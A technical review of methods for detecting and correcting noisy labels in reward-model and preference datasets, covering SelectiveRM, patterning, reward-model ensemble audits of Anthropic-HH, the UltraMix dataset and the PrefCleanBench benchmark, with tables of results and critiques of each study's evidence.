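$$\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\left[\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(t_i,\hat s_j)\right],\qquad \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}=\kappa,$$

where $z_i$ is a list of numbers representing the meaning of response $i$. Each label and each prediction can take part in at most $1/N$ of the movement. The reward model then trains on the label losses $\ell(t_i,\hat s_j)$, weighted by $T_{ij}$.

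If three nearly identical answers have the labels "good", "good" and "bad", and the model rates all three highly, the plan leaves out the "bad" label because it matches none of the ratings well. When $\kappa N$ is a whole number, there is always an optimal plan that uses each label fully or not at all. SelectiveRM is therefore close to deletion, although it selects labels again for every batch, so a dropped label can return.

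The experiments used individual responses instead of preference pairs. Pan and colleagues converted ratings of helpfulness (HelpSteer), overall quality (UltraFeedback) and severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF) into two classes, then flipped 20% of the training labels. They trained a small network on top of a frozen reward model and compared SelectiveRM with 15 methods for noisy labels. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the clean test labels that each model explained.

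| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| CSGN, which models how errors arise | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| ILDE, which softens each label separately | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM also had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, though its lead over ILDE on UltraFeedback was tiny and the paper gives no standard errors. Most of the gain came from leaving labels out. A version that ignored similarity between responses achieved 84% to 90% of the full method's reduction in mean squared error relative to the uncorrected model.

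Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5 7B and had DeepSeek-V3 judge its answers to requests designed to elicit harmful content. SelectiveRM raised the share of safe answers from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a set of toxic requests. With Llama-2 7B, the share rose from 95.3% to 96.5% on HarmBench and from 78.4% to 82.0% on the toxic requests.

A weak point of SelectiveRM is $\kappa$, the share to match. Performance peaked when $\kappa$ was close to the true share of correct labels, and Pan and colleagues set it to one minus Cleanlab's estimated error rate. But Cleanlab's estimates are less reliable outside tests with random flips, and using them on Anthropic-HH would make SelectiveRM discard well over a third of the labels.

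The theory has a similar gap, since Pan and colleagues bound the model's error only on the matched examples. They also expect correct labels to agree with those of similar responses, but two solutions to a math problem may differ by a single digit and deserve opposite labels.

### Weights aimed at a known bias

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies a method called patterning to reward models. The method reweights the data to change a measured behavior, here a preference for long and heavily formatted answers, and doesn't try to find wrong labels. RM-Bench measures this preference by presenting the same right and wrong answers in concise, detailed and formatted styles. The right answer has the richer style on Easy questions, the styles match on Normal questions, and the wrong answer has the richer style on Hard questions. A model that relies on style therefore does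 well on Easy and badly on Hard.

The first step is to train an ordinary reward model, for which the researchers used Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data. For each version they recorded the loss $\ell_i$ on each training pair, the average training loss $L$ and the loss $\phi_k$ on each benchmark split. The pair's "susceptibility" is

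$$\chi_{ki}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_k,\ \ell_i-L).$$

If versions with a lower loss on a training pair also tend to do better on Hard questions, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

The researchers chose a target $d=(2,-1,-2)$, meaning a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. They set the weights to

$$w_i=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}d)_i,$$

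where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix. It picks the smallest change in weights that would produce the target shift if effects simply added up, and $\alpha$ scales that change. They then trained a new reward model with these weights. A second version set targets for each of five subject areas, 15 targets in all. The table gives accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Test | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
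|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy hardly changed on Normal questions, where style doesn't help identify the better answer, so the model became less biased without getting better at judging content. The targets and the test both came from RM-Bench, which favors the method. Accuracy fell in both versions on RewardBench 2, a more independent check, though the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

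Results varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%. In code they stayed at 73% and 29%. On harmless requests that a model should answer instead of refusing, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced this drop to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, and confirmed the link with an ablation. Reducing the preference for long answers had also weakened what the model learned from these pairs about when not to refuse.

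About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the labels and used the weights' absolute values. They describe this as a heuristic because a swap affects training with a different strength than a negative weight. A swap is not evidence that the original label was wrong, since a correct label can still strengthen an unwanted habit. Length alone doesn't explain the weights, whose correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. Weighting by length alone overcorrected: it left Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more.

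### Substitutes for clean labels and their costs

| Method | What it relies on instead of clean labels | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| PACMR-DPO | Stable preferences when the prompt is reworded | Translation and extra passes through the model |
| Flipping-aware DPO | The model's probabilities and a simple formula for the error rate | A small regression |
| SelectiveRM | Agreement among similar responses and an estimated error rate | A matching problem for every batch |
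| Patterning | A benchmark with known answers | Sampling and a second training run |

PACMR-DPO, flipping-aware DPO and SelectiveRM can miss a bias that annotators share. If most labels favor longer answers, the model will prefer the longer answer however the prompt is worded, and the labels of similar responses will match that preference. Patterning can target such a bias, but only after someone has noticed it and built a benchmark for it, which then needs clean labels instead of the training data.

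Flipping-aware DPO requires the least computation because its features come from calculations that DPO already performs, and Xu and colleagues put its total computation at about that of DPO. PACMR-DPO updates its weights only every ten steps, and its forwards-and-backwards comparison avoids storing the much larger calculation needed for exact gradients. Its experiments ran on four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. SelectiveRM compares every label in a batch with every prediction, so a batch of 512, the size that worked best on PKU-SafeRLHF, requires about 262,000 comparisons. Patterning requires the most preparation, but its weights can be reused. The weights computed on Gemma 2 9B also reduced the bias of the 2B and 27B models without new sampling, and worked partially on Llama 3.1 8B.

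## Audits of real datasets with reward-model ensembles

Unlike experiments with planted errors, audits of real datasets have no known correct labels to check against, so researchers have to compare the labels with some other judgment. In January 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed using a vote among several reward models trained on the same dataset, and tested this on Anthropic-HH.

### Ten reward models and one dataset

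All ten reward models were versions of Llama 2 7B. Anthropic-HH has about 170,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues held back a tenth of them and trained every model on the remaining 153,000 or so, each time in a different random order. If $m_k$ is the margin that model $k$ gives a pair, the pair's mean margin and spread are

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}m_k,\qquad \hat s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(m_k-\hat\mu\right)^2}.$$

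The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs (roughly 38,000). In a follow-up paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (EMNLP 2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues repeated the audit on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They found a negative mean for about 15% of pairs and concluded that the summary labels were less noisy.

These figures are not label error rates, because the ensemble makes mistakes too. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and the ensemble independently misjudges a share $a$ of the pairs, the two disagree on $e(1-a)+a(1-e)$ of the pairs. A disagreement rate of 25% could therefore come from perfect labels and an ensemble that is wrong on 25% of pairs, from a perfect ensemble and 25% wrong labels, or from error rates of about 15% in both. A lower figure for summaries may just mean that preferences between summaries are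 easier to predict.

Because the models had trained on the pairs they scored, a mean that stayed negative is fairly strong evidence against the label. But some mislabeled pairs will have positive means, and the audit doesn't count them.

Training each of the ten models on a random half of the data would avoid this. For any given pair, about five models would not have been trained on it, and those five could be used to estimate both its mean and its spread. Training would take half as much compute in total, although each model would be somewhat less accurate.

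### What the spread adds to the mean

Two pairs can have the same mean margin for different reasons. For the near tie about an outdoor running routine, the mean was almost zero and the spread was 0.22. With ten models, no margin can differ from the mean by more than three times the spread, so all ten models scored the two responses almost equally, with margins between about −0.66 and +0.66.

Suppose an invented pair has one short, correct response and one detailed response that contains a mistake. Five models give it a margin of +1, which is a 73% probability for the recorded label, and the other five give it a margin of −1, which is 27%. The mean is again about zero, but the spread is 1. The models disagree because they have learned to weigh detail and correctness differently, which doesn't suggest that the responses are equally good. A person might find the answer obvious. Softening the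 label makes sense for the running pair, but the invented pair is a better candidate for a second human opinion.

The test-studying pair shows the opposite combination, a very low mean margin with a spread that is small relative to it. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one gives a paragraph of sensible study advice. The mean was −5.86 and the spread 0.75, so even the most favorable of the ten models gave a margin below −3.6, or a probability under 3% for the recorded label. All ten models scored the rejected response higher, and anyone who reads the pair will probably agree with that ranking.

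However, a high spread doesn't generally indicate a labeling error. Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by mean margin, divided them into 20 groups and averaged the spread within each. Spread was low and stable in the middle groups and rose towards both ends, where the mean margins most strongly contradicted or supported the labels. The pair with the strongest support among their examples has a mean margin of 9.16 and a spread of 0.99, which is higher than the spread of the test-studying pair. In it, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one supplies an address, so the label is not in doubt.

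Wang and colleagues suggest that models resist wrong labels to different degrees, and that very clear pairs may contain simple patterns that some models pick up more than others. A simpler explanation is that the models use different scales. If ten models judged every pair identically except that their margins differed in overall size by about a tenth, the spread would be about a tenth of the mean's size, and plotting it would give the same U. The two extreme examples fit this explanation, since the spread is 13% of the mean's size in one and 11% in the other. Dividing each model's margins by its typical margin before computing the spread would remove the effect, as would counting how many models reject the label.

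The spread also captures only one source of uncertainty, the order of the training data, because the models shared their base model and training pairs. Suppose each margin is the true margin plus a bias $b$ that all the models share, plus noise with variance $v$ that is independent across models. Averaging ten models cuts the variance of the noise to $v/10$ but does not change $b$. For the test-studying pair, the standard error of the mean is about 0.24, so different training orders would hardly have changed the verdict. If the crowd workers' labels had led all ten models to score confident-sounding answers too highly, the spread could be just as small and the verdict wrong. The six public reward models in Yeh and Li's committee were trained in more varied ways, so their agreement should be somewhat stronger evidence.

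Wang and colleagues' corrections all use the mean and not the spread, so they would treat the running pair and the invented pair the same way.

### Agreement with GPT-4

Wang and colleagues used the held-back pairs, which none of the ten models had trained on, to check whether a low mean margin indicates a wrong label. They sorted these pairs by mean margin into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 judge which response in each pair was better.

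| Group of 500 held-back pairs | Share of labels GPT-4 agreed with |
|---|---|
| Lowest mean margin | 16.4% |
| Mean margin nearest zero | 54.4% |
| Highest mean margin | 95.6% |

The standard errors are around 1 or 2 points, so these differences are far too large to be due to chance. Agreement also rose with the margin across the groups in between. But the held-back set has about 17,000 pairs, so the group with 16.4% agreement contains only the 3% with the lowest margins. Its low agreement doesn't show that most labels with a negative mean margin are wrong, because many of those means are barely below zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the labels about half the time.

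How much do GPT-4's own mistakes matter? If it errs at random on a share $g$ of the pairs, and a share $c$ of the labels is correct, it agrees with the labels on

$$c(1-g)+(1-c)g$$

of them. For $g$ below one half, this can't be lower than $g$, even if every label is wrong. Agreement of 16.4% therefore means that random errors affected at most 16.4% of GPT-4's verdicts in the lowest group. If they affected 9%, about 91% of the labels in that group were wrong.

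Checking labels with GPT-4 can't reveal errors that it shares with the reward models. If both favor longer answers, both will disagree with labels that correctly mark the shorter answer as better, and GPT-4's low agreement with those labels will seem to confirm that they are mistaken.

Wang and colleagues defend GPT-4 as a judge by pointing out that it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (93%). Those figures come from comparing the outputs of finished models, so they don't show how well GPT-4 judges the pairs that an audit disputes. Both are much higher than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers on Anthropic-HH, which suggests that the model comparisons were easier to judge.

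### Retraining on a tenth of the data at a time

To see what a reward model learns from each part of the dataset, Wang and colleagues next divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by mean margin, trained a new model from scratch on each group, and tested it on the held-back labels.

| Training group, from lowest mean margin | Result on held-back labels |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
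| Next 20% | About 50% accuracy |
| Next 50% | Clearly better than guessing |
| Highest 10% | Better than guessing, but not the best group |

Swapping the labels in the lowest two groups raised accuracy to roughly the level of normal data. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the mean margin can be used to find wrong labels.

The test is partly circular, because a pair is in the lowest group when its label contradicts what the ensemble learned from the whole dataset. Suppose 70% of labels favor the more detailed answer and the other 30% record a sincere preference for brevity. The ensemble learns to prefer detail and puts the brevity labels in the lowest group. A model trained only on that group learns to prefer short answers and agrees with about 30% of the held-out labels. If the group's labels are flipped before training, the model agrees with about 70%. The experiment would therefore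 give the same result even if the data contained no labeling mistakes.

The same goes for pairs that are correct but unusual. A model trained only on cases where the shorter answer is better will learn to prefer shorter answers in general. Such pairs might still be useful in a full dataset, where they correct an overly simple rule. The retraining does show that the swapped labels follow a pattern that predicts other people's choices, and that the ensemble had already learned this pattern.

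In a second experiment, a little closer to practice, Wang and colleagues started with the lowest-margin pairs and added steadily clearer ones. They found that it took a lot of good data to overcome the effect of the initial pairs. When they instead started with the clearest pairs and left out the lowest-margin ones, accuracy on the held-back labels no longer fell late in training.

Training loss on the highest group dropped almost to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose, a sign that the model had learned surface patterns. It may, for example, have learned to reward any refusal, which would be enough to get the pair about the singer's address right.

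### Swapping, softening and adaptive margins

The retraining results led Wang and colleagues to treat the groups differently. They swap the labels with the lowest means, or soften them with label smoothing. They also give every pair a target, the adaptive margin, which replaces the usual loss $\ell(m)$ with $\ell(m-\hat\mu)$. The more strongly the ensemble supports a label, the larger the gap the new reward model has to learn. (The printed formula subtracts $\hat\mu$ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but the description calls for the version here.)

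The follow-up merges softening and margins into one loss:

$$\sigma(\hat\mu)\,\ell(m)+\left[1-\sigma(\hat\mu)\right]\ell(-m).$$

The table shows how hard each treatment pushes the margin upwards when the new reward model is still undecided, at a margin of zero.

| Treatment | Disputed pair, mean −3 | Near tie, mean 0 | Clear pair, mean +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
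| Swapping disputed labels | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Soft labels set by the mean | −0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

An adaptive margin nearly eliminates a disputed label's effect on training but never reverses the label, whereas soft labels can. Soft labels also have little effect on near ties, and they stop changing the new model's margin once it equals $\hat\mu$.

Because of that last property, exchanging the two responses changes the sign of $\hat\mu$ but not the loss, so the recorded label has no influence of its own. The new model learns to copy the ensemble's average. In the Bayesian formula for flipped labels, this corresponds to an annotator error rate of 50%. The labels still affect the new model indirectly, because the ensemble was trained on them, but any preference that the ensemble failed to learn is lost.

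The treatments had mixed effects on separate tenths of the data. For pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles, softening did almost nothing and an adaptive margin helped slightly. For the highest tenth, combining the two worked best.

On the full dataset, the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. At 32 pairs per step, one pass through 153,000 pairs takes about 4,800 steps, so the decline began roughly as the second pass started. Models trained with swapped or softened labels stayed stable. This fits the idea that the decline comes from memorizing wrong labels, although stopping after one pass would avoid most of the decline.

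On the original held-out labels, the ordinary model reached a higher peak than the models trained on swapped or softened labels. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues attribute this to fitting noise, because the advantage disappeared on labels that GPT-4 had checked. That explanation is incomplete, since fitting random mistakes in the training data can't help a model predict random mistakes in other data. If the ordinary model did gain from the original labels that were swapped or softened for the other models, those labels must have followed a pattern. It could have been a bad habit that many crowd workers shared, or a legitimate preference that GPT-4 and the ensemble don't reflect.

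Accuracy on held-out pairs can't settle this. Wang and colleagues found that the differently trained reward models diverged mainly on the pairs whose labels are in doubt, those with low or near-zero means.

### Effects on the language models

The follow-up also used the reward models to train language models, and GPT-4 judged their responses to 100 prompts for each test. The table gives each treatment's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, against a language model trained with the ordinary reward model.

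| Treatment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 16 | 0 | 40 | 13 |
| Swapping | 56 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Swapping and adaptive margin | 53 | 12 | 42 | 18 |
| Soft labels set by the mean | 62 | 8 | 36 | 27 |

Swapping labels greatly improved harmlessness but made no difference to helpfulness. With only 100 prompts, leads of 11 or 12 points could be chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that labels on harmful prompts were especially noisy, and that learning to be harmless may conflict with learning to be helpful. This conflict could also explain the gain. If one part of a dataset favors full answers and another favors refusals, the training signal for harmful requests is inconsistent. Swapping the minority labels would make it consistent whether or not those labels were mistakes.

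On Reddit summaries, much of the benefit seems to come from teaching the model how strong each preference is, rather than from correcting label errors. An adaptive margin, which doesn't reverse any labels, produced a lead of 40 points on its own, while swapping labels alone produced 11.

All the treatments also raised scores on two general benchmarks of open-ended questions. On MT-bench, the average rose from 5.82 to between 6.11 and 6.32. On Arena-Hard, where the ordinary model's score is 50 by definition, the treated models scored 52.0 to 55.3. Their answers on Arena-Hard were 5% to 14% longer, which may have raised their scores if the judge tends to rate longer answers higher.

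There is also some evidence that swapping or softening labels makes training steadier. In the January study, Wang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Late in training, the drift became fast and erratic with the ordinary reward model and with the adaptive margin alone, but it grew at a constant rate with swapped or softened labels.

The group acknowledges the study's main weaknesses: it tested only 7-billion-parameter models, had no clean human dataset to compare against, and used ten training runs to score one dataset.

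### One reward model and five open datasets

A single ready-made reward model takes much less compute than an ensemble. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one, FsfairX, to audit five open DPO datasets. They scored both responses in every pair and counted how often the chosen one got the higher score.

In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), 20% to 30% of pairs were disputed. This is about the same share as in the Fudan group's audit of Anthropic-HH, even though the labels have very different origins. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's scores, which sometimes tie and leave the choice arbitrary. HelpSteer has human ratings instead of preferences, so Djuhera and colleagues built its pairs from an average that includes complexity and verbosity. A dispute over one of those pairs may reflect the averaging rule more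 than an annotator's mistake.

The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer disputes. Its creator made the rejected responses by inserting bugs into working code, so the right answer is known. This is of limited use for checking the scorer, because the chosen versions also contain explanatory comments that the rejected ones lack, and a reward model could rank many pairs correctly just by scoring commented code higher.

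An audit with one reward model has no spread of scores, so it can't show which disputes depend on that model. FsfairX had also been trained on UltraFeedback, one of the audited datasets, parts of which reappear in TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model, from the Skywork series, on TuluDPO and ORPO and found similar overall distributions of margins. The two models could still dispute different pairs. If each disputed a quarter of the data independently, both would dispute only about 6% of it.

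The audit's practical product was UltraMix, a new dataset selected from all five:

1. Keep pairs with a prompt that a language model rated good or excellent, that isn't very easy, and whose chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.
2. Drop pairs whose chosen response scores in the bottom quarter for its dataset. For the code dataset, keep only the top fifth.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves about 170,000 pairs.
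4. Add back 17,000 pairs, mainly math and code, and then 3,000 that ask for information or reasoning, with a slightly lower standard for the prompts.

The finished mixture has about 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO, and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math, code and instruction following.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
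|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix after step 3, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| Finished UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues trained, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The version after step 3 beat TuluDPO on only six of the eight, always by less than a point, and scored lower on code and instruction following for both models in the table. Most of the final gain came from restoring pairs that the strict filter had removed. The filter had reduced the share of prompts that ask for information or reasoning, and adding some of them back improved scores across the board.

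The UltraMix results don't isolate the effect of removing disputed pairs, because the recipe also selects for prompt quality, difficulty and topic. A smaller experiment on HelpSteer3, a newer human-labeled dataset, tests that step alone. Keeping only the pairs whose chosen response scored higher than the rejected one raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7 points, although Lin and colleagues had reported large gains from a similar rule. The gap filter discarded more than half of the data, and the comparison had no random subset of the same size, so the drop may come from having fewer pairs rather than worse ones.

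## Benchmark comparisons of models trained on cleaned data

The HelpSteer3 experiment tested one scorer and one treatment. Yeh and Li's benchmark PrefCleanBench (NeurIPS 2025) tests 13 cleaning methods with the same training procedure on four datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2.

### The methods and the measures

Two methods use GPT-4o as a judge and either remove the pairs it flags or swap their labels. Six more rely on reward scores. Two of those six remove or swap a fixed share of pairs with the lowest "reward gap", which is the mean margin across eight models trained on the dataset itself. The idea comes from Wang and colleagues' ensemble, but according to the paper's cost estimates, the eight are DPO models. Their margins therefore come from implicit rewards, so a poor result here may not apply to an ensemble like the original.

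The other four reward-based methods use the votes of six public reward models. Yeh and Li picked these models, which range from 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. The majority rule requires at least four votes against a label, and the unanimous rule requires all six.

Voting can make flags much more accurate. Suppose each model judges a clear pair correctly 80% of the time and the models err independently.

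| Rule | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 80% | 20% |
| At least four of six | 90% | 1.7% |
| All six | 26% | Under 0.01% |

Real committees do worse than this because their members have similar biases. Three of these six, for example, are built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

The last five methods are heuristics that don't assess which response is better. Two have a model tag each prompt by its content, then keep 6,000 prompts, either the ones with the most tags or a varied selection. The other three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response, and remove or swap pairs on that basis.

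The main experiments fine-tune Llama3-8B on the chosen responses in the version of the data being tested, then train it on the preference pairs with DPO. On 200 test prompts, GPT-4o compares the resulting model's responses with those of the model trained on uncleaned data, which gives a win-or-tie rate. A reward model from outside the committee also scores the responses, and the average score is on an arbitrary scale.

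### Results with Llama3-8B

Each cell gives the average score, followed by the win-or-tie rate.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 (68.0%) | 3.889 (68.0%) | 6.482 (66.5%) | 6.534 (63.5%) |
| Reward gap, swap | 5.248 (52.0%) | 4.114 (69.0%) | 6.125 (64.5%) | 5.207 (46.5%) |
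| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 (70.5%) | 4.253 (65.0%) | 8.478 (77.0%) | 6.834 (75.0%) |
| Majority vote, swap | 7.010 (69.5%) | 4.028 (63.5%) | 3.179 (55.0%) | 5.458 (49.5%) |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.113 (49.0%) | 4.189 (67.5%) | 6.928 (73.0%) | 5.657 (47.0%) |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best average score of all 13 methods on every dataset. The gain was large on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but small on UltraFeedback. It had the highest win-or-tie rate only on HelpSteer2. Keeping the prompts with the most tags gave higher rates on Anthropic-HH (76.0%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (78.0%).

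Voting also took fairly little compute. Scoring Anthropic-HH with all six reward models took less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, compared with up to 16 hours for training and running the eight DPO models. Judging the same dataset with GPT-4o cost about $350.

### Removing pairs or swapping labels

Five ways of flagging pairs have both a removal and a swapping version, which makes 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher average score in 16 of them. It also scored higher than the uncleaned data in 13, while swapping did so in only three, one of them by 0.005.

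Two of the four exceptions come from the unanimous vote. On Anthropic-HH, swapping the labels that all six models rejected scored 6.842, compared with 6.278 for removing those pairs. This fits the break-even rule for swapping, since unanimous flags should be right more often. On HelpSteer2, swapping also scored higher than removal (5.371 against 5.211), but both scores were far below the 6.509 for uncleaned data. The other two exceptions were on UltraFeedback, using the reward gap and one of the heuristics.

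To find out why swapping did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged prompts were just greetings, vague questions or product-description requests that included no product data. Responses to such prompts are usually generic or made up, and swapping the label doesn't improve them. Some flagged pairs also had correct labels, so swapping them makes them wrong.

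Djuhera and colleagues found similar weaknesses in prompts. Their language-model annotator rated 35% of HelpSteer prompts average or worse, compared with less than 25% in each of the other four datasets they studied. In most of the datasets, chosen responses to better prompts also received higher reward scores.

The real committee seems to be less accurate than an ideal one. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs with 200 wrong labels, an ideal committee's majority vote would flag about 180 wrong labels and 14 correct ones, so swapping all the flagged labels would leave only about 33 errors. But swapping labels by majority vote in the benchmark lowered the average score on three of the four datasets. Either many flagged labels were correct or, as the reading suggests, many flagged pairs had no good answer.

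Before DPO begins, a model trained on swapped pairs learns to imitate the responses that annotators rejected. The benchmark doesn't test the two stages separately, so some of the damage from swapping could come from this imitation.

Yeh and Li also looked at pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed. The two responses were usually about equally good or, in some cases, equally harmful. Yeh and Li argue that GPT-4o has an even chance of keeping a pair with two harmful responses, while the committee is more likely to remove it because its votes are mixed. But a mixed vote often keeps the pair, since six models voting at random would cast the four or more votes against the label needed to remove it only 34% of the time. The committee's advantage more likely comes from clearer pairs, where one model's mistake can't decide the outcome.

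### How much to delete

The voting methods and the GPT-4o judge determine for themselves how many pairs to flag. For the reward gap, Yeh and Li tried four deletion levels, with these average scores:

| Share deleted | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
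| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

On UltraFeedback, every level of deletion lowered the average score, and heavier deletion lowered it further. The win-or-tie rate nevertheless stayed between 58% and 68%. Across all four datasets, only six of the 16 cleaned versions scored higher than the uncleaned data.

Yeh and Li conclude that the best share to delete is between 20% and 30%, which they say matches the known noise in datasets such as Anthropic-HH. The scores don't support this well. The best average came from deleting 30% on Anthropic-HH, 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% on HelpSteer2, while on UltraFeedback deleting nothing was best. The scores also rise and fall unevenly as more data is deleted. On HelpSteer2, deleting 10% lowered the score by 0.85 points and deleting another 10% fully reversed the drop, which would be strange if the result depended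 mainly on how many wrong labels remained.

They also chose the deletion level for the main results after seeing how the trained models performed, and not always by the same measure. They reported the 20% level for both datasets, though it had the best average of the four only on PKU-SafeRLHF and the best win-or-tie rate only on UltraFeedback. Choosing the level this way favors the reward gap over voting, which had no such setting to tune, so it can't explain why voting did better.

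### Other algorithms and base models

Yeh and Li then tested majority-vote removal with seven alternatives to DPO, all on Llama3-8B. Removal raised the average score in 26 of 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores rose on all four datasets even with rDPO, whose loss already corrects for noisy labels, so cleaning still seems to help when the loss is robust.

Two of the 28 results look suspicious. With the CPO algorithm, removal lowered the HelpSteer2 average from 6.920 to 4.305, yet GPT-4o judged the cleaned model at least as good on 70.5% of prompts. With ORPO, the UltraFeedback average rose from 4.040 to 6.512, although no other Llama3-8B model in the benchmark scored above 4.253 on that dataset.

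Changing the base model gives a less favorable picture. The table shows how much majority-vote removal changed the average score under DPO.

| Base model | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | +0.00 |
| phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
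| Llama3.2-1B | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

The benefit depends much more on the dataset than on the model. It is consistent on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, and close to zero or negative on most of the others. The two datasets with clear gains contain many prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, and Wang and colleagues' largest gains from swapping labels were also on harmlessness. Labels on such prompts may be especially noisy. Another possibility is that different reward models score answers to these prompts similarly, so removing labels that conflict with some reward models' scores raises the trained model's score under another, whether or not those labels were wrong.

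Keeping the prompts with the most tags transferred less well, raising the average in 22 of the 28 tests with other algorithms but in only 7 of the 16 with other base models.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The win-or-tie rate overstates improvement because it counts ties as successes. If two models are equally good and GPT-4o judges them tied on 30% of prompts, each has a win-or-tie rate of 65%. In the main experiments, the rate was above 50% in 45 of 52 cases, but the average score rose in only 22. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had rates between 58% and 69%, but only three raised the average score. With 200 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

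GPT-4o both cleaned the data and judged the results, using the same instructions, which should have favored its own methods. But its removal method had win-or-tie rates below 50% on Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2, so any advantage was too small to bring it up to 50%. The instructions also include level of detail as a consideration, which could favor longer answers in every comparison. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts and report high agreement, but this check covered only one method on one dataset.

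They also rescored the responses with two other reward models. Majority-vote removal still beat the uncleaned data in seven of eight cases. The exception was on UltraFeedback, where one of the two reward models scored the uncleaned version higher than all 13 cleaned ones. Rescoring tests whether the result depends on the scorer, but not whether it would hold if the models were trained again, and the benchmark gives no error bars for variation between training runs.

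Comparing the two voting rules suggests that the results may vary a lot between runs. The majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule removes, so the three versions of each dataset are nested.

| Pairs in the training data | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 votes against the label | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| At most 5 votes against | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
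| All pairs | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |

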